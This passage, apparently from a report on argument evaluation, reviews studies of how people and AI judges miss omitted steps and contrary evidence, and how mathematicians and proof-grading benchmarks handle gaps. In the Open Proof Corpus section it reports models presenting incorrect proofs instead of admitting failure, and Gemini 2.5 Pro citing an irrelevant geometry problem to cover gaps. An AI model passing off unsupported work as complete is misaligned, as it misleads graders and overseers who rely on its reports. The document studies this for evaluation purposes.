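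(130 + 110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

Participants had to answer questions about the computer's rule correctly before they could start, so they had everything they needed to make this correction. A comparison group saw the same visible numbers, with a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden one. Both groups had the same information, but those with hidden numbers gave estimates biased towards their first guess.

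Few people made a partial correction. Among participants whose answers followed a stable, identifiable pattern, 87% either made the full correction or just averaged the visible numbers. This split seems to reflect whether people thought of the hidden numbers more than any widespread difficulty with the arithmetic.

Enke then tested that interpretation. In one version, the computer chose at random which four of eight numbers to show. Participants no longer had to work out how the computer had selected them, and they knew what the hidden numbers would be on average. Many still averaged only the numbers they could see. In another comparison, every hidden number was 70 whenever the participant had guessed "above", so correcting for the hidden numbers was equally easy for everybody. Some participants saw awkward numbers such as 104, 128 and 148, while others saw only 70s and 130s. Those with the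 awkward numbers ignored the hidden ones more often, even though they spent longer on the problem.

If arguments work the same way, a judge busy checking many complicated statements may be less likely to wonder what is missing. This is a conjecture, because nobody in these experiments was evaluating an argument. But the neglect also appears in less artificial tasks. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence that people ignore how their information was selected in an investment game where they learn from other people's results. The bias was worse when the other people were more sophisticated.

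### One-sided arguments and confidence

The participants in these studies overlooked causes or numbers. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) studied missing contrary arguments in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, and told participants plainly that those arguments existed. In one of their legal cases, a union representative visited a drugstore and insisted on speaking to employees on the shop floor, as he had for years. The manager had him arrested for trespassing, and the representative sued for false arrest.

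Participants read a neutral summary of each case. Some then read only the plaintiff's arguments, some only the defendant's and some both. They predicted how many of 20 people who had read both sides would vote for the plaintiff. The arguments added no facts to the summary, and a reader could easily have anticipated them. For instance, the store's main defence was that the union contract allowed the manager's demand, which the summary already mentioned.

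In an experiment with 137 students and six cases, students predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading only the plaintiff's side, 9.5 after reading only the defendant's side and 11.3 after reading both. The gap between the one-sided groups was larger when another 203 students watched actors argue two of the cases on video for about four minutes a side. They predicted an average of 12.6 votes after hearing only the plaintiff, 7.7 after hearing only the defendant and 9.9 after hearing both.

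Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. People who had been given only one side gave slightly narrower ranges than people given both, although they knew less and should have given wider ones. Their ranges averaged 10.4 votes against 11.1 in the first experiment, and 7.9 against 8.6 in the video experiment. People given one side were therefore slightly more confident, but their predictions were no more accurate.

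In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave 1,261 people an article about a school whose water supply was drying up and asked whether it should merge with another school. The full version had three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Most participants got a version with the neutral point and the arguments for only one side, without being told that anything was missing.

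People who read a one-sided version of the article considered their information just as adequate, and felt just as competent to decide, as people who read the full version. But those who read only the arguments for merging recommended it 33 percentage points more often than readers of the full article, and those who read only the arguments against recommended it 32 points less often. The one-sided readers were also more confident in their recommendations (71 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65).

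These readers had no way of knowing about the missing arguments, so it was arguably reasonable for them to feel well informed. Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that people outside the laboratory are often in the same position. Either way, a judge's feeling of having enough information is poor evidence of having it, since people who had only half the information felt it just as strongly.

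Gehlbach and colleagues also expected people to stick to their first recommendation after reading the missing arguments, but they were wrong. Among participants who then read the other side, overall support for merging became similar to that among readers of the full article, and average confidence fell from 71 to 67. Most kept their original view, but enough changed their minds to remove the overall bias. People may hold stronger opinions about real controversies than about a fictional school.

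### Which explanation fits best?

Readers may overlook a missing step because they fill it in themselves, as the principle of charity recommends. Readers of mathematical proofs do this constantly with routine steps, and it probably explains some of the omissions that Park and colleagues' participants let through. But it can't explain the other results, because Enke's participants would have reached the right answer if they had filled in the hidden numbers. Brenner and colleagues' participants would also have predicted better if they had supplied the opponent's arguments. People seem more willing to supply what an argument needs than what would count against it, although no experiment here compared the two directly.

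Another explanation is that readers judge whether an argument is coherent instead of whether its support is sufficient. An argument with no opposing considerations seems coherent, and a reader may mistake that for strength. Brenner and colleagues favour this explanation of their confidence results, and it fits Gehlbach and colleagues' results too. It applies less naturally to fault trees, because a list of reasons why cars break down doesn't form a story.

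Or readers may *stop once they agree with the verdict*. In Park and colleagues' study, people who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report errors, but that correlation is ambiguous because noticing an error can also reduce agreement. A comparison between the two versions of each verdict is more informative:

| Explanation | Error reports, verdict matching the label | Error reports, opposite verdict |
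|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Fabrication | 51% | 78% |

When the verdict was unwelcome, people reported more errors of every kind, even in clean explanations, but they were no better at telling explanations with omissions from complete ones. They reported errors more often in explanations with omissions than in complete ones, by 27 percentage points when the verdict matched the label and by 21 when it did not. Disagreement seems to make readers more suspicious without helping them find what is missing. Some of that suspicion may be reasonable, since an explanation that reaches the wrong verdict has probably ignored something even if nobody deleted a sentence from it.

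Agreement can't be the whole explanation anyway. Brenner and colleagues' participants had no personal stake in the lawsuits, and Enke's were estimating an average.

Tone also affects how often people report errors. Park and colleagues worded some explanations tentatively ("might", "perhaps") and others confidently ("definitely", "without doubt"). Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the tentative explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, while agreement and trust hardly changed. The reporting rates appear to include explanations without errors, because participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones. Part of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms, but the effect was strongest for omissions.

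The best-supported explanation is that readers have no list of what to expect, so the missing part never comes to mind. This explanation fits the fault trees and the hidden numbers, and it predicts that a reminder should help even if it reveals nothing new. Brenner and colleagues tested this prediction with 149 students who each read one side of two cases. Before predicting the votes, half of them rated whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than those they had read. The predictions of people who had read opposite sides differed by an average of 7.1 votes without that question and 2.7 with it.

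The students who answered the question rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker than the side they had read, so they did not think the opponent had a bad case. People apparently gave that case little thought unless somebody asked. Enke got a similar result, cutting neglect by about half with an on-screen instruction to pay attention to the numbers participants could not see.

Such reminders only help people who already know, or can work out, what is missing. The mechanics knew about the causes that the tree left out. Gehlbach and colleagues' readers could have wondered whether there was more to learn about the school, but they could not have worked out what the other article said. A judge in their position must get the information from someone else. If the presenter has it but has withheld it, the judge must also decide what the silence means. Experiments on strategic disclosure study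 that problem separately.

Reminders may also cause false alarms. Brenner and colleagues and Enke tested theirs on people who were in fact missing something, so their results don't show whether the reminders would also make people suspect gaps in complete arguments. Park and colleagues measured false alarms in an AI judge under different instructions. When they asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, the judge caught 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of clean explanations. Adding definitions of the three kinds of flaw raised detection of omissions to 79% with no increase in false alarms. When they also told the judge to check for a missing premise, it caught 90% of omissions but wrongly flagged half of the clean explanations.

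## How do mathematicians decide whether a gap in a proof matters?

A judge who looks for missing premises will find some even in sound arguments, so they need a way to tell which omissions matter. Mathematicians get a lot of practice at this because they hold proofs to a high standard but rarely write one out in full.

### Why readable proofs have gaps

Take the theorem that the product of two odd numbers is odd. A textbook author might write the numbers as 2k + 1 and 2l + 1, where k and l are whole numbers, and calculate

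(2k + 1)(2l + 1) = 4kl + 2k + 2l + 1 = 2(2kl + k + l) + 1

The result is one more than an even number, so it is odd. This is a perfectly good proof, but the author hasn't said that 2kl + k + l is a whole number, or cited the rules for multiplying out brackets. Those rules follow from axioms about numbers. A research paper that recorded every such step would be far too long to read.

The philosopher Don Fallis (2003) distinguishes several kinds of gap in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*. Sometimes the author has worked through a step and chosen not to write it down. Sometimes the author is confident a step works but has never checked it in detail, and perhaps nobody else has either. And sometimes the reasoning the author has in mind is wrong, though the gap can look the same on the page as the others.

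The usual test is whether a competent reader could fill the gap by standard methods. The limits on the reader and the methods are essential because, if a gap were acceptable whenever somebody could fill it, anyone could "prove" any provable theorem by stating it and calling it obvious, since a complete proof would fill the gap. Some philosophers hold that an argument is a proof if someone could rewrite it as a formal proof without changing its substance. But as Weber (2008) points out in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, this doesn't explain how mathematicians judge whether such a rewriting is possible.

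### A short proof with a missing warrant

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, analysed four students' attempts to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n, where n is a positive whole number. One attempt, slightly reworded, goes like this:

1. Let n² = 3x, where x is a whole number.
2. Then 3 divides n².
3. Since n² = 3x, n × n = 3x.
4. Thus 3 divides n.

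Suppose a judge checks whether each line is true. With n = 6, line 1 gives 36 = 3 × 12. It is true that 3 divides 36, that 6 × 6 = 3 × 12 and that 3 divides 6. The judge will also find no error with 15 or 300, because the theorem is true and has no counterexample.

Suppose the judge asks for the warrant from line 3 to line 4. Lines 2 and 3 only restate line 1, so the warrant must come from outside the argument. The student may have assumed that any number that divides n × n also divides n, which is false because 4 divides 6 × 6 but not 6. If the student had replaced 3 with 4 throughout, the first three lines would have been just as good, but the conclusion would have been false.

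The warrant must therefore use some property of 3 that 4 lacks. That property is being prime. If a prime number divides a product, it divides at least one of the numbers multiplied, and here both of them are n. The judge could also fill the gap with remainders. If 3 does not divide n, then n is either 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some whole number k, and the squares are

(3k + 1)² = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1

(3k + 2)² = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1

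Neither is a multiple of 3. Another of the four students proved the theorem this way.

So a mathematician can easily fill the gap, but Selden and Selden ruled that the argument was not a proof, because filling the gap amounts to proving the theorem.

### Students often miss the warrant

Selden and Selden considered only one of the four arguments valid. They showed all four to each of eight undergraduates who were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. At first, the students judged 15 of the 32 cases correctly, got 8 wrong and were unsure about 9. By the end of an hour-long interview, they had 26 right.

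The total number of correct judgments is not very informative by itself, because the eight students would have got 24 right between them by rejecting every argument. They rejected 10 of 24 flawed arguments at first and 18 of 24 at the end, and none of them rejected the valid proof at either point. Reflection therefore seems to have helped them detect more flawed arguments without causing false alarms, though one valid proof is a very weak test of this. The interviewer, who also taught the course, asked questions that kept the students thinking, so they might have improved less on their own.

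Most of the errors the students noticed were local, such as a misused symbol. They had the most trouble at first with an argument that supposes 3 divides n², immediately writes n = 3m, and then calculates that n² is a multiple of 3. Writing n = 3m assumes the conclusion, that n is a multiple of 3, so the calculation only recovers what was given. Only two students rejected the argument at first, but seven did by the end.

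A correct verdict doesn't show that a student found the gap. Weber describes an experiment by Alcock and Weber (2005) in which 13 mathematics undergraduates read a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason. Most of the students did not identify and check the warrants the proof relied on.

### Mathematicians rarely fill the gaps completely

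Weber asked eight mathematics professors to think aloud while they judged the same four student arguments and up to four harder ones from number theory. Between them they considered 225 statements that they could reasonably have questioned. They accepted 122 without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide about 6. In the other 77 cases they had doubts at first and then resolved them:

| How the mathematician resolved the doubt | Statements |
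|---|---|
| Proved the step | 15 |
| Gave an informal reason based on the mathematics | 33 |
| Relied on examples | 19 |
| Other | 10 |

One professor accepted a claim about 3ᵃ + 1 for every even number a after checking only that 3² + 1 = 10. The claim was true, but a student who offered that check as a proof would fail. Professors used examples better in seven of the 19 cases, where they worked through one example and saw from it why the statement had to hold in general.

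These mathematicians mostly became convinced that somebody could fill the gap, but did not fill it themselves. This saves a lot of time, and experts' hunches about number theory are usually right. But even an expert's approval is therefore often based on an estimate of what a full check would find.

Mathematicians seem to look for warrants more than students do. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they read six short arguments, including the four from Selden and Selden. The mathematicians' eyes moved between lines an average of 78.8 times per proof, compared with 53.3 for the undergraduates, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. The undergraduates spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians.

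For one argument, Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers looked at a line, went back to the previous one and then returned. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at steps that needed a warrant than at steps that did not, and undergraduates did it 5.0 more times. This fits the idea that mathematicians were looking for reasons to connect the lines. But the argument had six steps that needed a warrant and only two that did not, so part of the difference between the groups could have come from mathematicians rereading everything more often.

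Mathematicians' descriptions of how they check proofs are not entirely reliable. Several of Weber's participants said they first read through a proof to get its overall structure. But in the eye-tracking experiment, mathematicians had used half their reading time, on average, before they first looked at the last line. They may read longer proofs differently, but anyone who wants to teach another judge to check proofs should watch experts at work as well as interview them.

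### Competent for whom?

Inglis and Alcock also recorded how many readers accepted each argument:

| Argument | Mathematicians accepting (of 12) | Undergraduates accepting (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Student proof with many errors | 0 | 9 |
| Student proof using remainders | 7 | 11 |
| Student proof with the gap before "3 divides n" | 5 | 4 |
| Student proof that assumes n = 3m | 0 | 11 |
| Proof about the integral of 1/x | 6 | 11 |
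| Proof about prime numbers with a false step | 0 | 8 |

All the mathematicians rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes, but they split over the other three. Some rejected even the proof by remainders. One complained that the student had most of the ingredients but hadn't put them in the right order or explained them.

Both students made the same leap from n² to n, yet the mathematicians disagreed about the gap before "3 divides n" but all rejected the proof that assumes n = 3m. A charitable reader can suppose that the first student had the rule about primes in mind. The second student went on to prove something already given, which suggests confusion about what needed proving. Mathematicians may be using the rest of an argument to judge whether its author could have filled the gap.

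Weber's interviews show why mathematicians may reject a proof even when they can fill its gap. All eight professors recognised that the rule about primes would fill the gap before "3 divides n", but five ultimately rejected the proof, with reservations. They did not know which theorems the student was allowed to assume. One said "it would be silly to give this problem" to a class that had already seen the rule.

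The test can also go wrong in the other direction. One of Weber's harder arguments was a valid proof from the *American Mathematical Monthly*. Four of the eight professors could not establish whether one of its statements was justified. All eight were active researchers, but none specialised in number theory, and they had at most 45 minutes for all the harder arguments. A mathematician who works in a different field or is short of time may be unable to fill a gap that the journal's intended readers could fill.

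The argument about the integral of 1/x raises similar questions. The usual formula for integrating xᵏ fails at k = −1, so the author lets k approach −1 and shows that

(xᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / (k + 1)

approaches the natural logarithm of x. One mathematician thought the argument was probably valid but said "there's a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood". Another wanted to know how the author had defined the logarithm, since mathematicians often define it as this very integral. The author also gives no reason why the limit of the integrals should equal the integral of the limit. A standard theorem can supply one, so whether this gap is acceptable depends on who is supposed to be reading.

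Twelve mathematicians are too few to show how common such disagreements are. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports a study that asked 109 research mathematicians about a single argument in undergraduate calculus and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, which suggests that standards differ between fields. But those who rejected it were also more confident, so part of the disagreement may have arisen because they spotted a definite problem that the others missed.

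Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found strong agreement on the typical ones. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and they knew that colleagues might not share their view.

### Who checks that somebody can fill the gap?

An author who leaves out a step expects readers to fill it in, but readers may rely on the author instead. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, report that mathematicians sometimes check a proof line by line, sometimes check how its main parts fit together, and sometimes rely on other people having read it. If every reader relies on others, a gap can go unchecked.

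Journals appoint referees to prevent this, often only one per paper. Greiffenhagen, who drew on 95 interviews with editors of mathematics journals, found that referees can disagree about whether a proof has substantial gaps. Mathematicians also know that published papers contain many mistakes. A referee who knows an author's earlier work might reasonably trust them on a missing step. This trust is harder to justify for an AI model that often writes convincing but incorrect proofs.

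### Writing the standard down

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had to settle these questions before labelling more than 5,000 proofs by six AI models for *The Open Proof Corpus*. The problems came mostly from school and university competitions. Thirteen graders marked the proofs as correct or incorrect. All of them had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it.

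They were to accept a proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7 in ordinary marking. The written rules allowed some omissions and ruled out others:

| Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|
| Missing an edge case that is easy to settle | Generalising from a pattern without proving it |
| Skipping a step that follows without much reasoning | Calling a step trivial when it is not immediately obvious |
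| A small slip in calculation that is easy to fix | Leaving out heavy algebra, even if the method is outlined |
| Citing a theorem with a Wikipedia article | Citing a source that a quick online search cannot find |

The corpus developers had told the models not to skip steps or call them trivial. If a model did so anyway, graders were to assume that it could not derive the step. A referee, by contrast, might give a colleague the benefit of the doubt.

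The models' behaviour gives some support to this strictness. They wrote more than 1,700 incorrect solutions but said they couldn't solve the problem in only 114, and o3 wrote 109 of those. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from 2004 in over 15 solutions, often to problems unrelated to geometry. It seemed to do this where it was stuck, so a grader would have been wrong to assume that the citation filled the gap.

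Two graders independently marked about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each grader makes a mistake with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p ≈ 0.05, an error rate of about 5% per grader. The true rate may be higher, because two people can easily overlook the same subtle gap and so agree on the wrong answer. For much of the project, graders also saw a list of possible flaws written by an AI model, which could have led both to notice, or miss, the same things.

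Dekoninck and colleagues found that most of the disagreements came from errors that one grader had overlooked, and few from unclear rules. This is a better result than the split over the gap before "3 divides n", but the comparison is rough because many proofs in the corpus contain plain mistakes that would be unacceptable under any standard. The rules had also benefited from a trial in which four experienced graders marked about 300 proofs and raised every ambiguity they noticed.

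Anyone who trains or tests a judge needs a written standard of this kind. Suppose developers ask 12 mathematicians whether the proof with the gap is valid and get the same 5–7 split as Inglis and Alcock. A judge trained on those labels would be given the same proof marked both valid and invalid, and no single verdict could match more than 7 of the 12 labels. Dekoninck and colleagues avoided part of this problem by putting the same rules in the instructions for their AI judges.

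The standard also determines what counts as a false alarm. In an invented test of 100 proofs, 20 contain a false step, 20 skip a routine step and 60 do neither. A judge flags all 40 proofs in the first two groups. If the standard forbids skipping routine steps, the judge has found every flawed proof and raised no false alarms. If the standard allows it, the judge has wrongly flagged 20 of 80 acceptable proofs, a false-alarm rate of 25%. Detection and false-alarm rates from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both report which omissions they allowed.

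Written rules still leave some cases open. Under the corpus's rules, one grader might pass the proof with the gap because "3 divides n" follows easily from a well-known theorem. Another might fail it because the missing step is the whole difficulty of the problem, and the author hasn't shown that they know how to justify it. Adding "because 3 is prime" would probably satisfy both. Graders who will meet such cases need marked examples as well as rules.

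## How well do AI judges notice missing steps and missing cases?

An AI judge might pass an argument with a gap for at least three reasons. It may not look for the missing item, it may fill the item in without noticing that the presenter left it out, or it may notice the gap but treat it as unimportant. The remedy depends on the reason, since a reminder to look for gaps would do little for a judge that already notices them but treats them as unimportant.

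### Finding deleted lines

In the easiest test, *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models both an original document and a copy missing about 10% of its lines, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. For instance, an original might begin 117, 121, 125, 129, and the copy might leave out 121. A short program could solve every example by comparing the two texts.

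Fu and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines *precision* (the share of the lines the model named that were really missing) and *recall* (the share of the missing lines that the model named).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If ten lines are missing and a model names eight lines, six of which are actually missing, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is about 67%. A model that copied the whole original would have perfect recall but a low F1.

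The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% when it reasoned before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6% with reasoning, and GPT-4o, which does not reason first, averaged 42.0%. No model scored above 40.0% on the code changes.

Models found added lines much more easily than missing ones. Fu and colleagues inserted text from the Harry Potter books into poems and code changes, at the same rate as the deletions, and asked three models to find it. All three scored close to 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. On poems with missing lines, the same models scored 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2%.

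Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model assigns a weight to each piece of the text it has been given and combines information according to those weights. An inserted line can receive a large weight, but a deleted line has no position in the copy to receive one.

To test this idea, they put a label reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. These gains fit the explanation but don't establish it, because the labels also showed where the gaps were and how many there were, which would help any reader whether or not the explanation is right. A row of underscores in the same places helped less, so the wording of the label mattered too.

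Reasoning raised average scores only modestly, from 63.6% to 71.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 66.9% to 69.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models wrote about 8,000 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) per example, more than the average input of 5,000.

These models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do. The comparison with inserted lines is more informative because it shows that a model can be excellent at finding added text and still overlook what is missing. A judge of an argument usually has a harder task than these models did, since it has no complete original to compare against.

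### Checking a list and completing one

Without an original to compare against, a judge must work out what a complete argument would contain. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a simple version of this problem in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They showed models 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one task the model judged separately whether each word fitted the rule, and in the other it listed every word that did. Both tasks required the same knowledge, and the model could see all the words.

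| Model | Reasoning | F1 when judging each word | F1 when listing the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | None | 0.769 | 0.483 |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 0.932 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.1 | Low | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 0.961 | 0.881 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Low | 0.999 | 0.964 |

Even a little reasoning nearly eliminated the gap, probably because the model could apply the rule to each word before it answered. Writing the rule as a short computer program also worked, and three smaller Qwen2.5 models scored at least 0.978 that way without any reasoning.

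Most arguments have no rule that settles what belongs in them. Chen and colleagues also asked models to write tests for computer programs from a description in ordinary language, and scored the tests by how well they separated correct programs from faulty ones. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 0.650 to 0.864, still below the 0.960 it got when it judged the programs directly. Reasoning didn't clearly improve GPT-5.1's score. But this is weaker evidence about missing cases, because most of the bad tests that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail demanded the wrong output.

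Their review experiment is closer to a judge's work. They gave each model a definition and an answer key meant to list all the words with that meaning in the lexical database WordNet. Some keys were complete, some had two wrong words added and some had two correct words removed. The model could propose both removals and additions. The three Qwen2.5 models below have 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

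| Reviewer | Wrong entries caught | Missing entries found | Unneeded additions per complete key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

A reviewer has to think of a word missing from an answer key before checking whether it belongs there. Suppose the definition is "a long seat for several people" and the key contains "sofa" and "couch". Checking those two words shows that both are right, but not whether the key should also contain "settee". Chen and colleagues show that even a reviewer who judges individual words perfectly can't confirm that a list is complete by checking the words on it, unless something else reveals how many words it should contain.

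The largest model found more missing words mainly by suggesting many more words. It recovered 37.5% of two missing words, or 0.75 per key. If it also made about 5.46 wrong suggestions per incomplete key, as it did for complete ones, then

0.75 / (0.75 + 5.46) ≈ 0.12

so only about one suggestion in eight was right. The same calculation gives about one in five for the 14B model. Some of the suggestions that counted as wrong may have been real synonyms that WordNet lacks, but anyone using the 72B model as a reviewer would still have to sort through a lot of bad advice.

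To remove the doubt about synonyms, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 review answer keys for the 15-word lists, where the rule determines every correct entry. It caught 94.3% of the wrong entries and 63.6% of the missing ones, but it also proposed removals from 64.0% of the complete keys and additions to 54.4% of them. Subtracting these false-alarm rates leaves 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones (95% confidence interval −1 to 20).

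This subtraction probably understates GPT-5.1's skill as a reviewer. The model got credit only for naming the exact missing word, but any addition it proposed to a complete key counted as a false alarm. Still, a proposed addition was weak evidence that a key was incomplete, since the model proposed additions to more than half of the complete keys.

If reviewers mostly remove entries, they make lists more accurate but no more complete. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a school assessment system with AI-generated answer keys. An evaluator attributed 316 failures to answers missing from the keys and 33 to wrong answers in them. The ratio is very uncertain, because when the evaluator rechecked the same failed items, it repeated only a quarter of its verdicts.

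### A judge that supplies the missing rule

In a proof, the missing item may be a rule that connects two statements, and a judge may supply it without being asked. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, describe an example. They gave models numbered facts and rules and asked for proofs in which each step cited everything it used. In one proof, the model QwQ-32B argued as follows:

1. "Operational" is true, from an earlier step.
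2. "Dispensers" is true, from Fact 2.
3. Therefore "Controlled" is true.

Rule 5 of the problem states that "Operational" and "Dispensers" together imply "Controlled". QwQ-32B did not cite this rule, and without it the conclusion doesn't follow, because "Operational" and "Dispensers" could be true while "Controlled" is false.

Wu and colleagues' system rejected the step. It uses a language model to translate each step into formal logic, and a theorem prover called Prover9 to test whether the cited premises imply the conclusion. They also tested judges that relied on a language model alone, which accepted the step. Wu and colleagues infer that these judges filled in the rule from the context or from their own assumptions.

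That is plausible, but the verdict alone doesn't show that the judges failed to notice the omission. They may have seen that the step needed Rule 5, found it in the problem and decided that the missing citation was trivial. Many mathematicians would do the same, but it was a fault here because the task required citing every premise. The same habit would do more harm if the problem had not contained Rule 5 and the judge had assumed something like it.

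Wu and colleagues also compared verdicts with those of human annotators across a larger sample. The language-model judges were Gemini 3 Pro and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, one of which reasoned before giving its verdict. Even with reference solutions, they agreed with the annotators on only 77–87% of steps. The system with Prover9 agreed on up to 98.8% without reference solutions.

Some of the disagreements went the other way. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected a valid step with this form:

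1. A or B is true.
2. If A is true, there is no infection.
3. If B is true, there is no infection.
4. Therefore there is no infection.

The two cases cover every possibility, so nothing is missing. The judge apparently didn't recognise that the support was complete when the presenter compressed it into one step. A judge can therefore be too lenient about one gap and see another that doesn't exist.

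### How AI marks differ from experts' marks

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares AI judges with expert graders on longer proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to recent competition problems, and human experts graded 1,860 steps from those solutions. The experts marked a step as failing if it was wrong, lacked enough support or relied on an earlier fault. Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 AI verifiers on the same steps.

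They report the ordinary and harmonic means of two rates, the share of correct steps that a verifier accepts and the share of faulty steps that it flags. Calling these rates a and b, the scores for GPT-4.1 are

(a + b) / 2 = 0.5617

2ab / (a + b) = 0.2466

GPT-4.1's two calculated rates are about 98% and 14%. Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers accepted nearly every step, so 98% must be the share of correct steps it accepted and 14% the share of faulty steps it flagged. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4 gives 97% and 44%. GPT-5 did best, with at least 79% on both rates. These figures combine missing support with outright errors, so the models could be better or worse at detecting missing support alone.

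*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used university mathematics instead of competition problems. Five AI models attempted 272 problems, and 48 experts marked the proofs from 0 to 1, with at least 0.9 counting as a pass. Seven AI judges then marked the proofs with the randomness setting at zero.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% and DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%. These totals look close, but they hide many errors in both directions. Take 1,000 proofs, of which experts pass 677 and fail 323. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly fails 12.3% of the good ones, or 83, and wrongly passes 39.6% of the flawed ones, or 128. It therefore passes

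677 − 83 + 128 = 722

which is near the experts' total although 211 of its verdicts are wrong. GPT-5.2 Pro wrongly passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs. Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient judge, passed 74.8% of them.

Whether the AI judges marked higher or lower than the experts depended on the subject. In combinatorics, which deals with counting and arranging objects, Llama 4 Maverick's marks averaged 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 below the experts. Gonzalez and colleagues explain that experts often accept unstated steps in standard calculations of complex integrals, while the AI judges penalised them.

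The experts took off marks for missing assumptions, false premises and steps that did not connect. One proof about algorithms assumed that a graph (a network of points and links) was finite, although the problem allowed any graph. The assumption let the proof reach its conclusion, but only for finite graphs. Another proof, in graph theory, assumed the correspondence it was supposed to prove and ignored the requirement that the graph be connected. AI judges often gave partial credit to proofs with a persuasive structure. For Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, marks also rose slightly with the amount of mathematical typesetting.

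Stricter instructions barely changed how closely GPT-5.2 Pro's marks matched the experts'. Gonzalez and colleagues gave it one set of marking criteria that allowed steps trivial to an expert, and another that penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. The correlation was 0.69 under the first and 0.67 under the second. The experts used only the more permissive criteria, so a judge that followed the strict ones perfectly might well have matched them less closely. But the proofs' average marks fell only slightly under the strict criteria (from 0.957 to 0.926 for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs), which suggests that the AI judges mostly applied their own standard under both sets of criteria.

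### Separating critical errors from justification gaps

A grading prompt can do more than demand strictness. It can tell the judge what to do with a step that may be true but lacks a reason. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, wrote such a prompt for proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The judge must sort every problem it finds into one of two categories:

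- A *critical error* breaks the chain of reasoning, as when somebody concludes from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D.
- A *justification gap* is a step whose conclusion may be correct but whose argument is incomplete.

After a critical error, the judge skips everything that depends on it but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases in a case split. After a justification gap, the judge assumes the step's conclusion is true and checks the rest. The prompt forbids the judge to fill gaps itself, and a proof with gaps doesn't count as correct.

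The student proof's jump from "3 divides n²" to "3 divides n" is a justification gap, because the conclusion is true and only the reason is missing. With 4 in place of 3, the same jump would be a critical error, because the conclusion would be false. The two proofs would look almost identical, so the judge has to search for a counterexample before it can classify the step. If it mistakes the error for a gap, it will check the rest of the proof on a false assumption.

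This separation lets a judge report missing support without having to show that the step is false. In Huang and Yang's system, the model that wrote the proof then gets the report and can supply the missing reason. The system accepts a proof only if it passes five separate checks. With GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4, it solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems. Both the grading prompt and the repeated attempts and corrections contributed to that result.

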